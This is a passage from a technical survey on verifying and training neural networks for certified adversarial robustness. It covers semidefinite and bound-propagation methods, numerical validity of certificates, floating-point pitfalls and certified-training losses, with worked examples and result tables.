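$$c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(s)\le g^\top s+\tfrac12\Big[\lambda\big(\rho^2-\|\hat s\|_2^2\big)+\tfrac1\lambda\|\phi\|_2^2\Big],\qquad \phi_i=\max\{c_i-g_i+\lambda\hat s_i,\ g_i-\lambda\hat s_i,\ 0\}.$$

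They derive it from a semidefinite relaxation, but we can also check it one neuron at a time. Every number $s_i$ satisfies

$$c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_i)-g_is_i\le\tfrac\lambda2\big(s_i^2-2\hat s_is_i\big)+\tfrac1{2\lambda}\phi_i^2 ,$$

which follows from maximising a quadratic function separately for positive and negative $s_i$. Adding these inequalities over all neurons gives the theorem, because $\sum_i(s_i^2-2\hat s_is_i)=\|s-\hat s\|_2^2-\|\hat s\|_2^2\le\rho^2-\|\hat s\|_2^2$.

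For a ball centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ makes the constant term $\rho\|\phi\|_2$, whereas the box gives $\rho$ times the sum of the entries of $\phi$. This explains the factor of up to $\sqrt n$ mentioned earlier. Chiu and colleagues prove that their constant is the best possible for balls centred at zero. For other centres, they have no such guarantee and rely on experiments.

The two-neuron example shows the gain when the input ranges over the unit disc instead of the box. The neuron inputs $(x_1+x_2,\;x_1-x_2)$ then fill a disc of radius $\sqrt2$. With both slopes equal to $\tfrac12$, the constant term is 1, and the bound is $x_1+1\le2$, which is the true maximum. Lines built for the box around the disc of neuron inputs have a constant term of $\sqrt2$ and give $x_1+\sqrt2\le1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$.

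SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter $\lambda$ per layer. Its largest test network, a convolutional classifier for the CIFAR-10 image dataset, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights. Chiu and colleagues allowed changes of Euclidean length up to $8/255$ and used a single V100 graphics processor. SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images, taking 73 seconds per image, and an attack failed on 72.5%. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and adding branching raised this to only 5% and took 289 seconds per image. Multiplying the layer norms, which takes about a second for the whole network, certified 47.5%.

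The result for the norm product shows how unusual these networks are. Chiu and colleagues had trained all of them to have a small Lipschitz constant, which reduced their accuracy. One of the MNIST networks classifies 87.5% of images correctly, compared with 98.5% for an ordinarily trained network with the same layers.

### Keeping the shape of a tilted ellipsoid

SDP-CROWN is much weaker on ordinary networks, where its axis-aligned ellipsoids can be far too large. Affine-image SDP-CROWN, from November 2026, keeps the tilted shape of the true ellipsoid. It gives every neuron its own multiplier $\lambda_i$ in the inequality above. The constant term then depends on the largest value of $\sum_i\lambda_i(s_i-\hat s_i)^2$. If $s-\hat s=W(x-\hat x)$ and $x$ lies within distance $\rho$ of $\hat x$, this value is $\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of

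$$M=W^\top\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,W .$$

Limiting this eigenvalue exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler upper bound based on a theorem by Gershgorin. For any positive numbers $l_i$, the largest eigenvalue is at most

$$\max_i\Big(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{l_j}{l_i}|M_{ij}|\Big).$$

For example, the matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 1 and off-diagonal entries 2 has largest eigenvalue 5. Equal $l_i$ give a bound of 6, while $l=(2,1)$ gives exactly 5. The method optimises the $l_i$ along with the multipliers and slopes. In convolutional layers most entries of $M$ are zero, so a graphics processor can compute these sums quickly.

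The table compares certified accuracy on 200 images under Euclidean-norm perturbations. The tests used RTX 4090 GPUs and limited the branching methods to 150 seconds per image. β-CROWN is the branching method within α,β-CROWN.

| Network and radius | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with branching | Survived an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large, small Lipschitz constant, 8/255 | 6% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
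| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 29.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST, trained against attacks, 0.25 | 2.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 24% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against attacks, 32/255 | 12.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

The norm product certified nothing on the last four networks. Affine-image SDP-CROWN took 4 to 25 seconds per image on them without branching, and at most 49 seconds with it. These are large improvements, but the four networks have only about 5,000 to 6,000 neurons each. The network with 65,000 neurons has a small Lipschitz constant, so there is still no evidence that the method works on ordinary networks of that size. The method also applies only to ReLU networks, and in these experiments it kept the tilted shape only for the first layer of the ordinary networks.

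### Small cones against α,β-CROWN

The results above favour semidefinite information for Euclidean balls. For boxes, Maleki and colleagues compared their cone method with α,β-CROWN on convolutional networks trained to be certifiable, using 300 MNIST and 200 CIFAR-10 images. They ran α,β-CROWN on a TITAN Xp graphics processor with 12 GiB of memory, with limits of 120 seconds per property and 10,000 subproblems.

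| Network (training method) and allowed change per pixel | Small cones | α,β-CROWN | Survived an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (interval bounds), 0.1 | 88.33% | 87.33% | 88.67% |
| MNIST (Wong and Kolter), 0.1 | 69.67% | 70.00% | 72.33% |
| MNIST (Wong and Kolter), 0.3 | 51.00% | 48.33% | 51.33% |
| MNIST (CROWN-IBP), 0.15 | 8.00% | out of memory | 32.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (CROWN-IBP), 2/255 | 39.50% | 39.50% | 39.50% |

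CROWN-IBP is a training method that combines interval bounds with bound propagation. The two verifiers differed most on the third network, by eight images. Their average times were similar on MNIST, at 43 seconds for the cone method and 40 for α,β-CROWN, but on CIFAR-10 the cone method took about 305 seconds and α,β-CROWN about 120.

The out-of-memory result shows a practical advantage of a fixed relaxation, whose size does not depend on how many cases remain unsettled. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that α,β-CROWN might have finished with more memory or different settings, and a certified accuracy of 8% is of little use. With a larger budget, α,β-CROWN can continue splitting undecided cases, while the cone bound does not improve. The comparison therefore supports using cones when memory is limited, but not as a general replacement.

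### Choosing a method

The norm of the perturbation is the first thing to consider, followed by the size of the network and how it was trained. The number of classes matters mainly for semidefinite methods, because solving a separate problem for each rival class takes them so long. The sizes and times below come from the experiments above and will differ on other hardware.

| Perturbation and network | What to try first | If that is inconclusive or too slow |
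|---|---|---|
| Box, network trained to be certifiable | α,β-CROWN, within a few minutes per image | small cones, especially if memory runs out |
| Box, a few hundred neurons, about ten classes | linear bounds, then small cones, both in under a minute | the semidefinite method for the remaining rivals, at up to an hour per image on average |
| Box, several hidden layers, about ten classes | α,β-CROWN | separate semidefinite programmes split by layer, at 10 to 15 minutes per image |
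| Box, 100 classes or more | α,β-CROWN | the joint semidefinite programme, at about 35 minutes per image |
| Euclidean ball, small Lipschitz constant, up to 65,000 neurons | the norm product, which takes about a second | SDP-CROWN or its affine-image version, at up to about a minute per image |
| Euclidean ball, ordinary ReLU network of about 5,000 neurons | affine-image SDP-CROWN, in under half a minute | the same method with branching, at up to 150 seconds per image |

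## Checking that a bound is valid and measuring how loose it is

A computed bound on the worst-case margin is invalid if it lies below the true worst case. A valid bound may still be too high to be useful. We check validity first because an invalid bound produces false certificates, whereas a loose bound only leads to missed certificates.

### Why a solver's value is not yet a bound

A semidefinite solver returns a matrix $P$ for the lifted problem and multipliers for the inequality that proves an upper bound. The value at $P$ may lie below the true worst case, so only the multipliers can prove a bound. They do so if the matrix built from them has no negative eigenvalue, but solvers enforce this condition only up to a tolerance.

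*Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) reports results for six graph-partitioning problems. These are minimisation problems, so the primal value should never be below the dual value. On four of the six, the solver SDPT3 returned a primal value below the dual value, and it reported normal termination each time. The relative errors were below $10^{-7}$, which is harmless unless a decision depends on the sign of a number close to zero, as it sometimes does in certification.

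### Repairing a dual solution

Let $v=(1,x,z)$ collect the input and the neuron outputs, and let $M$ be the matrix from the multiplier method for networks. For every real run of the network on an allowed input,

$$d-c^\top z\;\ge\;v^\top Mv .$$

This requires the inequality multipliers to be nonnegative, so we first set any negative ones to zero and recompute $M$. If $M$ then has no negative eigenvalue, $d$ is a valid bound. If its smallest eigenvalue is $-\delta$, the right side is at least $-\delta\|v\|_2^2$, and therefore

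$$c^\top z\le d+\delta R,\qquad\text{where }R\ge\|v\|_2^2\text{ for every allowed run.}$$

Adding $\delta$ to every diagonal entry of $M$ removes the negative eigenvalue but loosens the bound by $\delta R$. Interval bounds on the neurons are enough to compute $R$.

A 2-by-2 example shows why this matters. Suppose a rival's score is $s$, with $s^2\le1$, and the true class always scores 0.99. The rival wins at $s=1$. With one multiplier $\lambda$, the matrix is

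$$M=\begin{pmatrix}d-\lambda&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\lambda\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ and $d=1$, the eigenvalues of $M$ are 0 and 1, which proves $s\le1$. Suppose the solver stops slightly early and returns $\lambda=0.5$ and $d=0.98$. Using 0.98 as the bound would give a margin of $-0.01$ and certify an input that is not robust. But the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is now about $-0.0101$, and $\|v\|_2^2=1+s^2\le2$. The corrected bound is therefore $0.98+2\times0.0101=1.0002$, which no longer certifies the input.

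The correction grows with the size of the network. With 10,000 neurons, each scaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$, $R$ is about 10,000. An eigenvalue of $-10^{-6}$ then loosens the bound by 0.01, and one of $-10^{-4}$ loosens it by 1, which is enough to lose many certificates. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) includes this correction in the function that its first-order solver minimises. Every step then gives a valid bound, and the minimisation also tends to push the negative eigenvalue towards zero.

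The value used for $\delta$ must not be too small. On a large convolutional network, Dathathri and colleagues estimate the smallest eigenvalue in 0.2 seconds with the Lanczos method, whereas a full decomposition takes 5 minutes. Lanczos approaches this eigenvalue from above, so it can understate $\delta$. They therefore use it only for the intermediate steps and compute the final bound from the full decomposition.

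Even a full eigenvalue decomposition contains rounding errors, which the 2007 paper handles with a theorem by Weyl. If the computed eigenvalues and eigenvectors reproduce $M$ up to an error matrix $E$, each true eigenvalue is within $\|E\|$ of the computed one. We can bound $\|E\|$ with directed rounding, which rounds each operation in the safe direction, and add the result to $\delta$. On the largest partitioning problem, with 600 vertices, the solver took 125 seconds and computing the rigorous bound took another 6. Across all six problems, the bound was loose by at most about three parts in 100 million.

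The same correction works for second-order cone constraints. It weakens the bound by the length's excess over its limit, multiplied by a bound on the matching variable. *Global Optimization for Cardinality-constrained Minimum Sum-of-Squares Clustering via Semidefinite Programming* (2022) corrects its bounds in a similar way and advises tailoring the correction to the problem to keep it small.

### What floating-point arithmetic adds

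The repair covers rounding inside the certifier but not inside the network. Our certificates describe a network that computes exactly, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and changing the order of operations can also change a sum. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of summation, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, since it would still analyse the exact network rather than the deployed one.

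Some standard assumptions also fail in code. The activation function SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. LipSDP's assumption that slopes are never negative is then false for the program that runs. Exporting a network to another format can introduce further differences. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to prevent such differences by giving the model, its exported graph and its certificates one shared definition in the proof assistant Lean.

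Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that refute the robustness claims of an exact verifier. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether slack protects looser methods from floating-point error, using a formally verified certifier based on a global Lipschitz constant. On three ordinary image classifiers, false certificates appeared only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, a search found none for any test image.

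An attacker who controls the weights can do much better. Murray added $10^6$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic these changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But in single precision, numbers near $10^6$ are $1/16$ apart, so rounding loses much of the signal. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same method gave 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

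Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this problem. Murray instead bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball, and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. The table compares the certified accuracy of this check with that of GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that can also account for rounding.

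| Network | Lipschitz check, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz check, single precision | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

Neither method lost any certificates in double precision. For ordinary networks, running the model in double precision therefore seems the simplest remedy when it is fast enough, but the accounting is still needed to rule out manipulated weights.

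### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

Sometimes the solver fails outright. Interior-point methods work inside the feasible set, so they need the problem to be strictly feasible, meaning that some feasible $P$ has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that the relaxations of deep ReLU networks tend to lose strict feasibility.

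When a neuron is always off and its computed upper limit is zero, the relaxation forces the average of $z^2$ to be zero, so every feasible $P$ has a zero eigenvalue. On the dual side, proving $z\le d$ from $z^2\le0$ requires a multiplier of at least $1/(4d)$, which is 250,000 for $d=10^{-6}$. No finite multiplier proves $z\le0$, so the multipliers keep growing as the solver runs, and rounding errors grow with them.

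Ueda and colleagues removed such neurons before solving, so the neurons cannot explain their results. Ueda and colleagues also prove that one neuron with very small incoming weights and bias is enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of every feasible $P$ close to zero. A deeper network has more neurons, so it is more likely to contain one like this.

The first experiment measured the effect by finding the feasible $P$ with the largest possible smallest eigenvalue. It used MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, images reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, and 512-bit arithmetic. This eigenvalue fell from $2\times10^{-5}$ with two layers to $4\times10^{-9}$ with eight, and was indistinguishable from zero with ten. The second experiment used full-size images and measured how often an ordinary solver reduced the gap between primal and dual values to $10^{-6}$.

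| Layers | Original relaxation | ReLU equation relaxed by 0.01 | Hidden-layer bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The ReLU equation and the upper limits on hidden neurons affected strict feasibility most, and the two remedies in the table target these constraints. Rescaling the matrix, rescaling the weights, and replacing the ReLU with a leaky version hardly helped. Overall, the existing methods failed on 41% of the problems, and removing the hidden-layer bounds solved 88% of those.

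Ueda and colleagues' conclusion that the hidden-layer bounds do more harm than good seems too strong, because they measured the loss in tightness only on problems that every method could solve, which excludes nearly all the deeper networks. In Raghunathan and colleagues' tests, most certificates depended on these bounds. Since dropping a constraint never makes an upper bound invalid, we can solve the problem with and without the hidden-layer bounds and keep the smaller repaired bound.

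The evidence for larger networks is also limited. The researchers tested four benchmark networks with 100 neurons per layer, on one problem each. Two had smallest eigenvalues of $5\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, larger than in the small two-layer networks that caused no trouble. Facial reduction, the standard remedy for a missing interior, rewrites the problem in fewer dimensions. The researchers did not try it because it requires solving further semidefinite problems that may also be unstable.

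### Lower bounds from scenarios

We need a lower bound to judge how loose a valid upper bound is. Any point $z$ in the uncertainty set gives a lower bound. Checking every extreme point of a polytope would give the exact worst case, but there are usually too many.

Alternating maximisation finds good points with little computation. The expression $w^\top(Az+b)$, with $w$ in the unit ball, is easy to maximise over $w$ or $z$ alone, so we alternate between the two until the value stops rising.

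Suppose the method starts at $(a,b,c)=(1,\,0.2,\,-0.5)$ for the vector $(a-b,\,b-c,\,c-a)$ over the box from $-1$ to $1$. The vector is then $(0.8,\,0.7,\,-1.5)$, and $w$ points along it. The coefficients of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are proportional to $2.3$, $-0.1$ and $-2.2$, so the best corner is $(1,-1,-1)$. The vector has length 2.83 there, so the method reaches the true maximum after one round. It can also get stuck below the maximum. For $|z+0.1|$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$, starting at $-0.5$ leads to the left end and a value of 0.9, while the maximum is 1.1. Several starting points are therefore worth trying.

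When there is also a decision $x$ to optimise, Bertsimas, den Hertog and colleagues use this procedure, which they adapt from *Robust Optimization for Models with Uncertain Second-Order Cone and Semidefinite Programming Constraints*. They look for points $z$ and vectors $w$ at which the current $x$ violates the constraint, add them to a list, solve the problem again with only the listed constraints, and repeat. For a minimisation problem, this gives a lower bound on the robust optimum, because the list contains only some of the constraints $x$ must satisfy. If $A$ does not depend on $x$, the list needs only the points $z$. The worst points for the solution of the safe approximation make a good first list.

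### Attacks on networks

For a network, the usual lower bound comes from a projected gradient ascent attack. We start from an allowed input, take a step that increases the rival's margin, move back to the nearest allowed input if the step left the set, and repeat. The largest margin found is a lower bound on the worst-case margin, and if it is positive, the input that produced it is a counterexample to robustness.

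Dathathri and colleagues compared such attacks with their semidefinite bounds on 500 images per network. The last column gives the difference between the previous two, which is the share of images that neither method settled.

| Network and allowed change per pixel | Correct | Survived the attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained with a linear relaxation, 0.1 | 92.8% | 81.2% | 80.2% | 1.0% |
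| MNIST, convolutional, trained against attacks, 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, trained against attacks, 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 31.2% |

A gap like the 31 points in the last row can come from a weak attack, a loose relaxation, or a solver that stopped too early. On small networks, the first-order solver's results were close to those of an interior-point solver, so stopping early was not the main problem there. The same comparison is impossible on the convolutional networks, where the interior-point method would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

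### The rank-one test and rounding

The bound is exact if the relaxed solution $P$ has rank one. In the two-neuron example from the section on quadratic relaxations, the two largest eigenvalues of $P$ are 4.91 and 1.5, so their ratio is about 3, far below the 1,000 that Zhang required.

A high ratio is only a numerical indication. To confirm it, we read the input from the first column of $P$, move it into the allowed set if necessary, and run the network on it. If the actual margin is close to the repaired upper bound, we know the worst case to within the difference between them.

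The same rounding gives a lower bound when the rank is higher. In the two-neuron example, the first column gives the input $(1,0)$, where the neuron outputs add up to 2. This is the true maximum, although the relaxation's value is 2.41. But the first column holds averages, so it can be useless in symmetric problems. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the average is the zero vector, so we need the random signs described earlier. A rounded input is also a natural starting point for an attack.

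### Deciding what to report

| Result | Conclusion | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired upper bound is negative for every rival class | certified | report the perturbation set and the arithmetic that the certificate covers |
| An attack finds an allowed input that the network misclassifies | refuted | run the deployed network on that input to confirm it |
| Neither | undecided | tighten the bound, split the input region, or report no result |

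Running the attack first makes sense because it takes little time, and if it succeeds, the bound is unnecessary. A robust input can still end up undecided, which Maleki and colleagues call a false negative.

Splitting the input box can settle an undecided case without a better relaxation. In the two-neuron example, let the true class have a constant score of 2.3. The semidefinite bound on the margin is then $0.11$, which is inconclusive. If we cut the box at $x_2=0$, the bound is about $-0.11$ on each half, so the whole box is safe. Splitting the box works well with a handful of inputs, but for an image with hundreds of pixels it is usually better to split on the state of an unstable neuron, as branch-and-bound methods do.

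The annual competition for neural network verifiers sensibly does not penalise undecided cases. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one false certificate cancels 15 correct results. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check.

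When reading published results, these are the errors to look for:

- The norm is missing. Murray's comparison used a Euclidean radius of 0.3 for the Lipschitz check on MNIST and a change of 0.0107 per pixel for GPUPoly. That box fits inside the ball, so GPUPoly had the easier task, which the percentages alone do not reveal.
- The test sample is small. With 200 images and a certified accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 images it is 1 point.
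- Timeouts are left out. If a method certifies 60 of 100 images, fails on 10 and runs out of time on 30, its certified accuracy is 60%, not 86%.
- The bounds cover only some classes. Ueda and colleagues chose one random rival per image, which is fine for studying solver failures, but a certificate for a ten-class problem needs all nine.
- The percentages have different denominators. Some papers count all test images and others only those that the network classifies correctly. At an accuracy of 80%, certifying 40% of all images is the same as certifying half of the correct ones.

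## Training a model so that its robustness can be certified

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a classifier robust. At each training step, an attack searches for a harmful change to each image, and the optimiser reduces the loss on the changed images. The resulting networks withstand attacks well, but verifiers usually fail to certify them in a reasonable time (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

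The reason is that two networks can behave identically and still have very different bounds. Suppose $x$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and two networks give a rival the margins

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-3.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)-3.5 ,$$

where the second network has two hidden neurons with the same input. Both margins equal $x-1.5$, so the worst case is $-0.5$ and the rival never wins. Interval arithmetic gives $-0.5$ for the first network and $1.5$ for the second. An attack finds the same worst case for both, so adversarial training gives the optimiser no reason to prefer the network that we can certify.

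A model can be trained to minimise an upper bound on its worst-case loss. If $m_k$ is the margin of rival $k$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+\sum_k e^{m_k})$. This increases with every margin, so replacing each $m_k$ by an upper bound on its worst case gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. An attack gives only a lower bound on that loss. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that minimising a lower bound draws the optimiser towards weights for which the attack is weak. Minimising an upper bound leads the optimiser to avoid weights for which the bound is loose.

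### Two bounds from robust optimisation

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, derive two training losses that treat the network as a whole instead of bounding each layer separately. For one hidden layer, write a rival's margin as

$$m(x)=v^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)+\beta ,$$

where $v$ is the rival's output weights minus the true class's.

Their first method, aRUB (approximate robust upper bound), uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear until some neuron switches on or off. For a small change $\delta$, the margin is therefore $m(x)+\nabla m(x)^\top\delta$, and its largest value over changes of size at most $\rho$ is

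$$m(x)+\rho\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_* ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The training loss uses this expression in place of every margin. It works for any norm and any number of layers, but it is not a guarantee, because a larger change can switch on a neuron that the gradient at $x$ leaves out. In tests on tabular data with a limit on each input's change, the aRUB loss was at least as high as the loss under attack 99% of the time at $\rho=0.01$ and 79% of the time at $\rho=1$.

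The second method, RUB, gives a guarantee when $\rho$ limits the sum of the absolute changes. We can derive it in four steps.

1. Split $v$ into $v^+-v^-$, with both parts nonnegative. With $s=W(x+\delta)+b$, the term $v^{+\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is convex in $\delta$, and $-v^{-\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is concave.
2. Replace the concave term by a linear one. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_j)\ge t_js_j$ for any $t_j$ between 0 and 1,
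$$m(x+\delta)\le v^{+\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-\sum_jv^-_jt_js_j+\beta .$$
3. Maximise the right side. It is convex in $\delta$, so its maximum is at a corner of the perturbation set, where a single input changes by $\rho$ or $-\rho$. With $n$ inputs, there are only $2n$ corners to check.
4. Choose the $t_j$. Every choice is valid, and Bertsimas and colleagues set $t_j=1$ if neuron $j$ is on at $x$ and $t_j=0$ if it is off.

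Conjugate functions give the same formula, and for deeper networks the split is repeated layer by layer. The method depends on the shape of the perturbation set, because a box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, while an $\ell_1$ ball has $2n$.

For example, let $m(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-0.8$, with $x=(0.5,0)$ and $\rho=1$. The margin at $x$ is $-1.3$, and only the second neuron is on. The largest absolute entry of the gradient is 1, so aRUB gives $-0.3$ and the input wrongly appears safe. The true worst case is $0.2$, at $(0.5,1)$, where the first neuron has switched on. Evaluating RUB at the four corners gives $0.7$, a valid but loose bound. Setting $t_2=0$ would have given exactly $0.2$, so the fixed choice of $t$ can make the bound looser.

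### Comparison with adversarial training

Bertsimas and colleagues trained more than 40,000 networks on 46 tabular datasets from the UCI collection and on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR. The networks in the main comparison have three hidden layers of 200 neurons. The table gives results for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The first three columns show accuracy under attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, and the last three show the accuracy that the RUB bound certifies when the total change to the image is limited. The researchers chose the settings separately for each column, so a row can combine results from several networks.

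| Training method | Attack, 0.1 | Attack, 0.3 | Attack, 1 | Certified, 2.8 | Certified, 14 | Certified, 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUB | 65.1% | 56.2% | 55.8% | 86.0% | 76.2% | 67.0% |
| aRUB, total change | 65.8% | 29.0% | 10.0% | 85.6% | 69.6% | 47.5% |
| aRUB, change per pixel | 79.8% | 67.9% | 12.2% | 76.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.4% | 73.1% | 31.2% | 78.8% | 19.2% | 15.6% |
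| Ordinary | 58.3% | 21.8% | 16.4% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 9.9% |

Adversarial training is the most accurate under attack at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, though aRUB nearly matches it at 0.1. RUB is the most accurate at 1, but its lead at large radii is doubtful. The paper reports 38% accuracy for RUB even at a radius of 5, which exceeds the whole range of pixel values. At that radius an attacker could turn any image into any other, so no classifier could be more than 10% accurate on ten equally common classes. The attacks must therefore have missed changes that would have made the model misclassify images.

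The certified results are better evidence for RUB because they do not depend on an attack. They also show that adversarially trained networks are hard to certify. On MNIST with a total change of 14, these networks kept 96.7% accuracy under attack, but the RUB bound certified only 15.4% accuracy. RUB training raised the certified accuracy to 89.8%.

On CIFAR, RUB was less accurate under attack than adversarial training at every radius and in all three norms tested. It had the best certified accuracy only for total changes of about 5.5 or more. At a total change of 0.55, its certified accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 49.3% for adversarial training and 51.3% for aRUB.

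| Training method | Batches per second, tabular data | Batches per second, images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 713 | 473 |
| aRUB, change per pixel | 19 | 56 |
| RUB | 65 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial | 4.5 | 3.7 |

RUB is slow on images because it runs two modified copies of the image for every input value, or 1,568 copies for an MNIST image. aRUB is a reasonable choice when nobody needs a certificate, since it is about 15 times as fast as adversarial training on images and about as accurate for small changes.

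### The gradient certificate of 2018

aRUB uses the gradient at one point, which is why it can miss a neuron that switches on nearby. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had earlier bounded the gradient everywhere, for networks with one hidden layer. Their method is now mainly of historical interest, but it was one of the first two to train networks against a certificate, along with Wong and Kolter's linear method.

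If each of $d$ inputs can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin rises by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest sum of absolute gradient entries. The gradient is $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$, where $s$ holds the slopes of the $h$ hidden neurons, each between 0 and 1. Letting the slopes vary independently gives the bound

$$m(x)+\varepsilon\max_{s\in[0,1]^h,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\,t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s ,$$

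because the best $t_i$ is the sign of the $i$th gradient entry. This is a quadratic problem over a box, similar to MAXCUT.

To relax it, write $s=(1+r)/2$, so that each $r_j$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and collect the variables in $y=(1,t,r)$, which has $D=1+d+h$ entries. The maximum is then that of $\tfrac14y^\top My$ for a matrix $M$ that depends only on the weights. Replacing $yy^\top$ by any $P\succeq0$ with diagonal entries at most 1 gives the semidefinite bound

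$$m(x)+\frac\varepsilon4\max_P\operatorname{Tr}(MP).$$

In $M$, the constant 1 must multiply $t$. The matrix printed in the paper pairs the 1 with the slope variables instead, which can make the bound too small.

The relaxation does not involve the image, so one solution for each pair of classes covers every input. However, a semidefinite problem takes about 10 minutes to solve, which is far too slow for a training step. Duality avoids solving it. For any vector $c$,

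$$\operatorname{Tr}(MP)=\operatorname{Tr}\big((M-\mathrm{diag}(c))P\big)+\sum_jc_jP_{jj}\;\le\;D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_j\max(c_j,0),$$

where $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all eigenvalues are negative. The inequality holds because the trace of $P$ is at most $D$ and each $P_{jj}$ lies between 0 and 1. The best $c$ gives equality.

Training adds the right side to the ordinary loss as a penalty for each pair of classes, and adjusts $c$ together with the weights. Computing the gradient of the largest eigenvalue requires only the corresponding eigenvector, which the Lanczos method finds quickly. Each step picks one class at random and updates its nine pairs instead of all 45. Any $c$ gives a valid bound, so a certificate is available throughout training. Raghunathan and colleagues found this certificate almost as good as the one from solving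 the semidefinite program in full.

Their MNIST network had 500 hidden neurons and misclassified 4.2% of the unchanged test images. The bound proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could raise the error above 35%. Networks trained with simpler penalties on the weight norms had higher error than that under an actual attack. The comparison with a network of the same size trained by Wong and Kolter's linear method is more surprising:

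| Network trained with | Error under attack | Gradient bound on the error | Linear bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network appears to have almost no robustness under the bound used to train the other, although the lifted relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues certifies about 80% of the images for both. The gradient penalty does not discourage unstable neurons, which loosen the linear bound. Comparing training methods with a single verifier may therefore show which network suits that verifier rather than which is more robust.

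### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training sets a maximum sensitivity in advance, whereas with a gradient penalty the final sensitivity depends on the result of the optimisation. LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds this constant, is convex in its multipliers when the weights are constant. During training the weights also vary, so the constraint matrix contains products of multipliers and weights, and the constraint is no longer convex. Fixing the multipliers makes it convex in the weights but loosens the bound.

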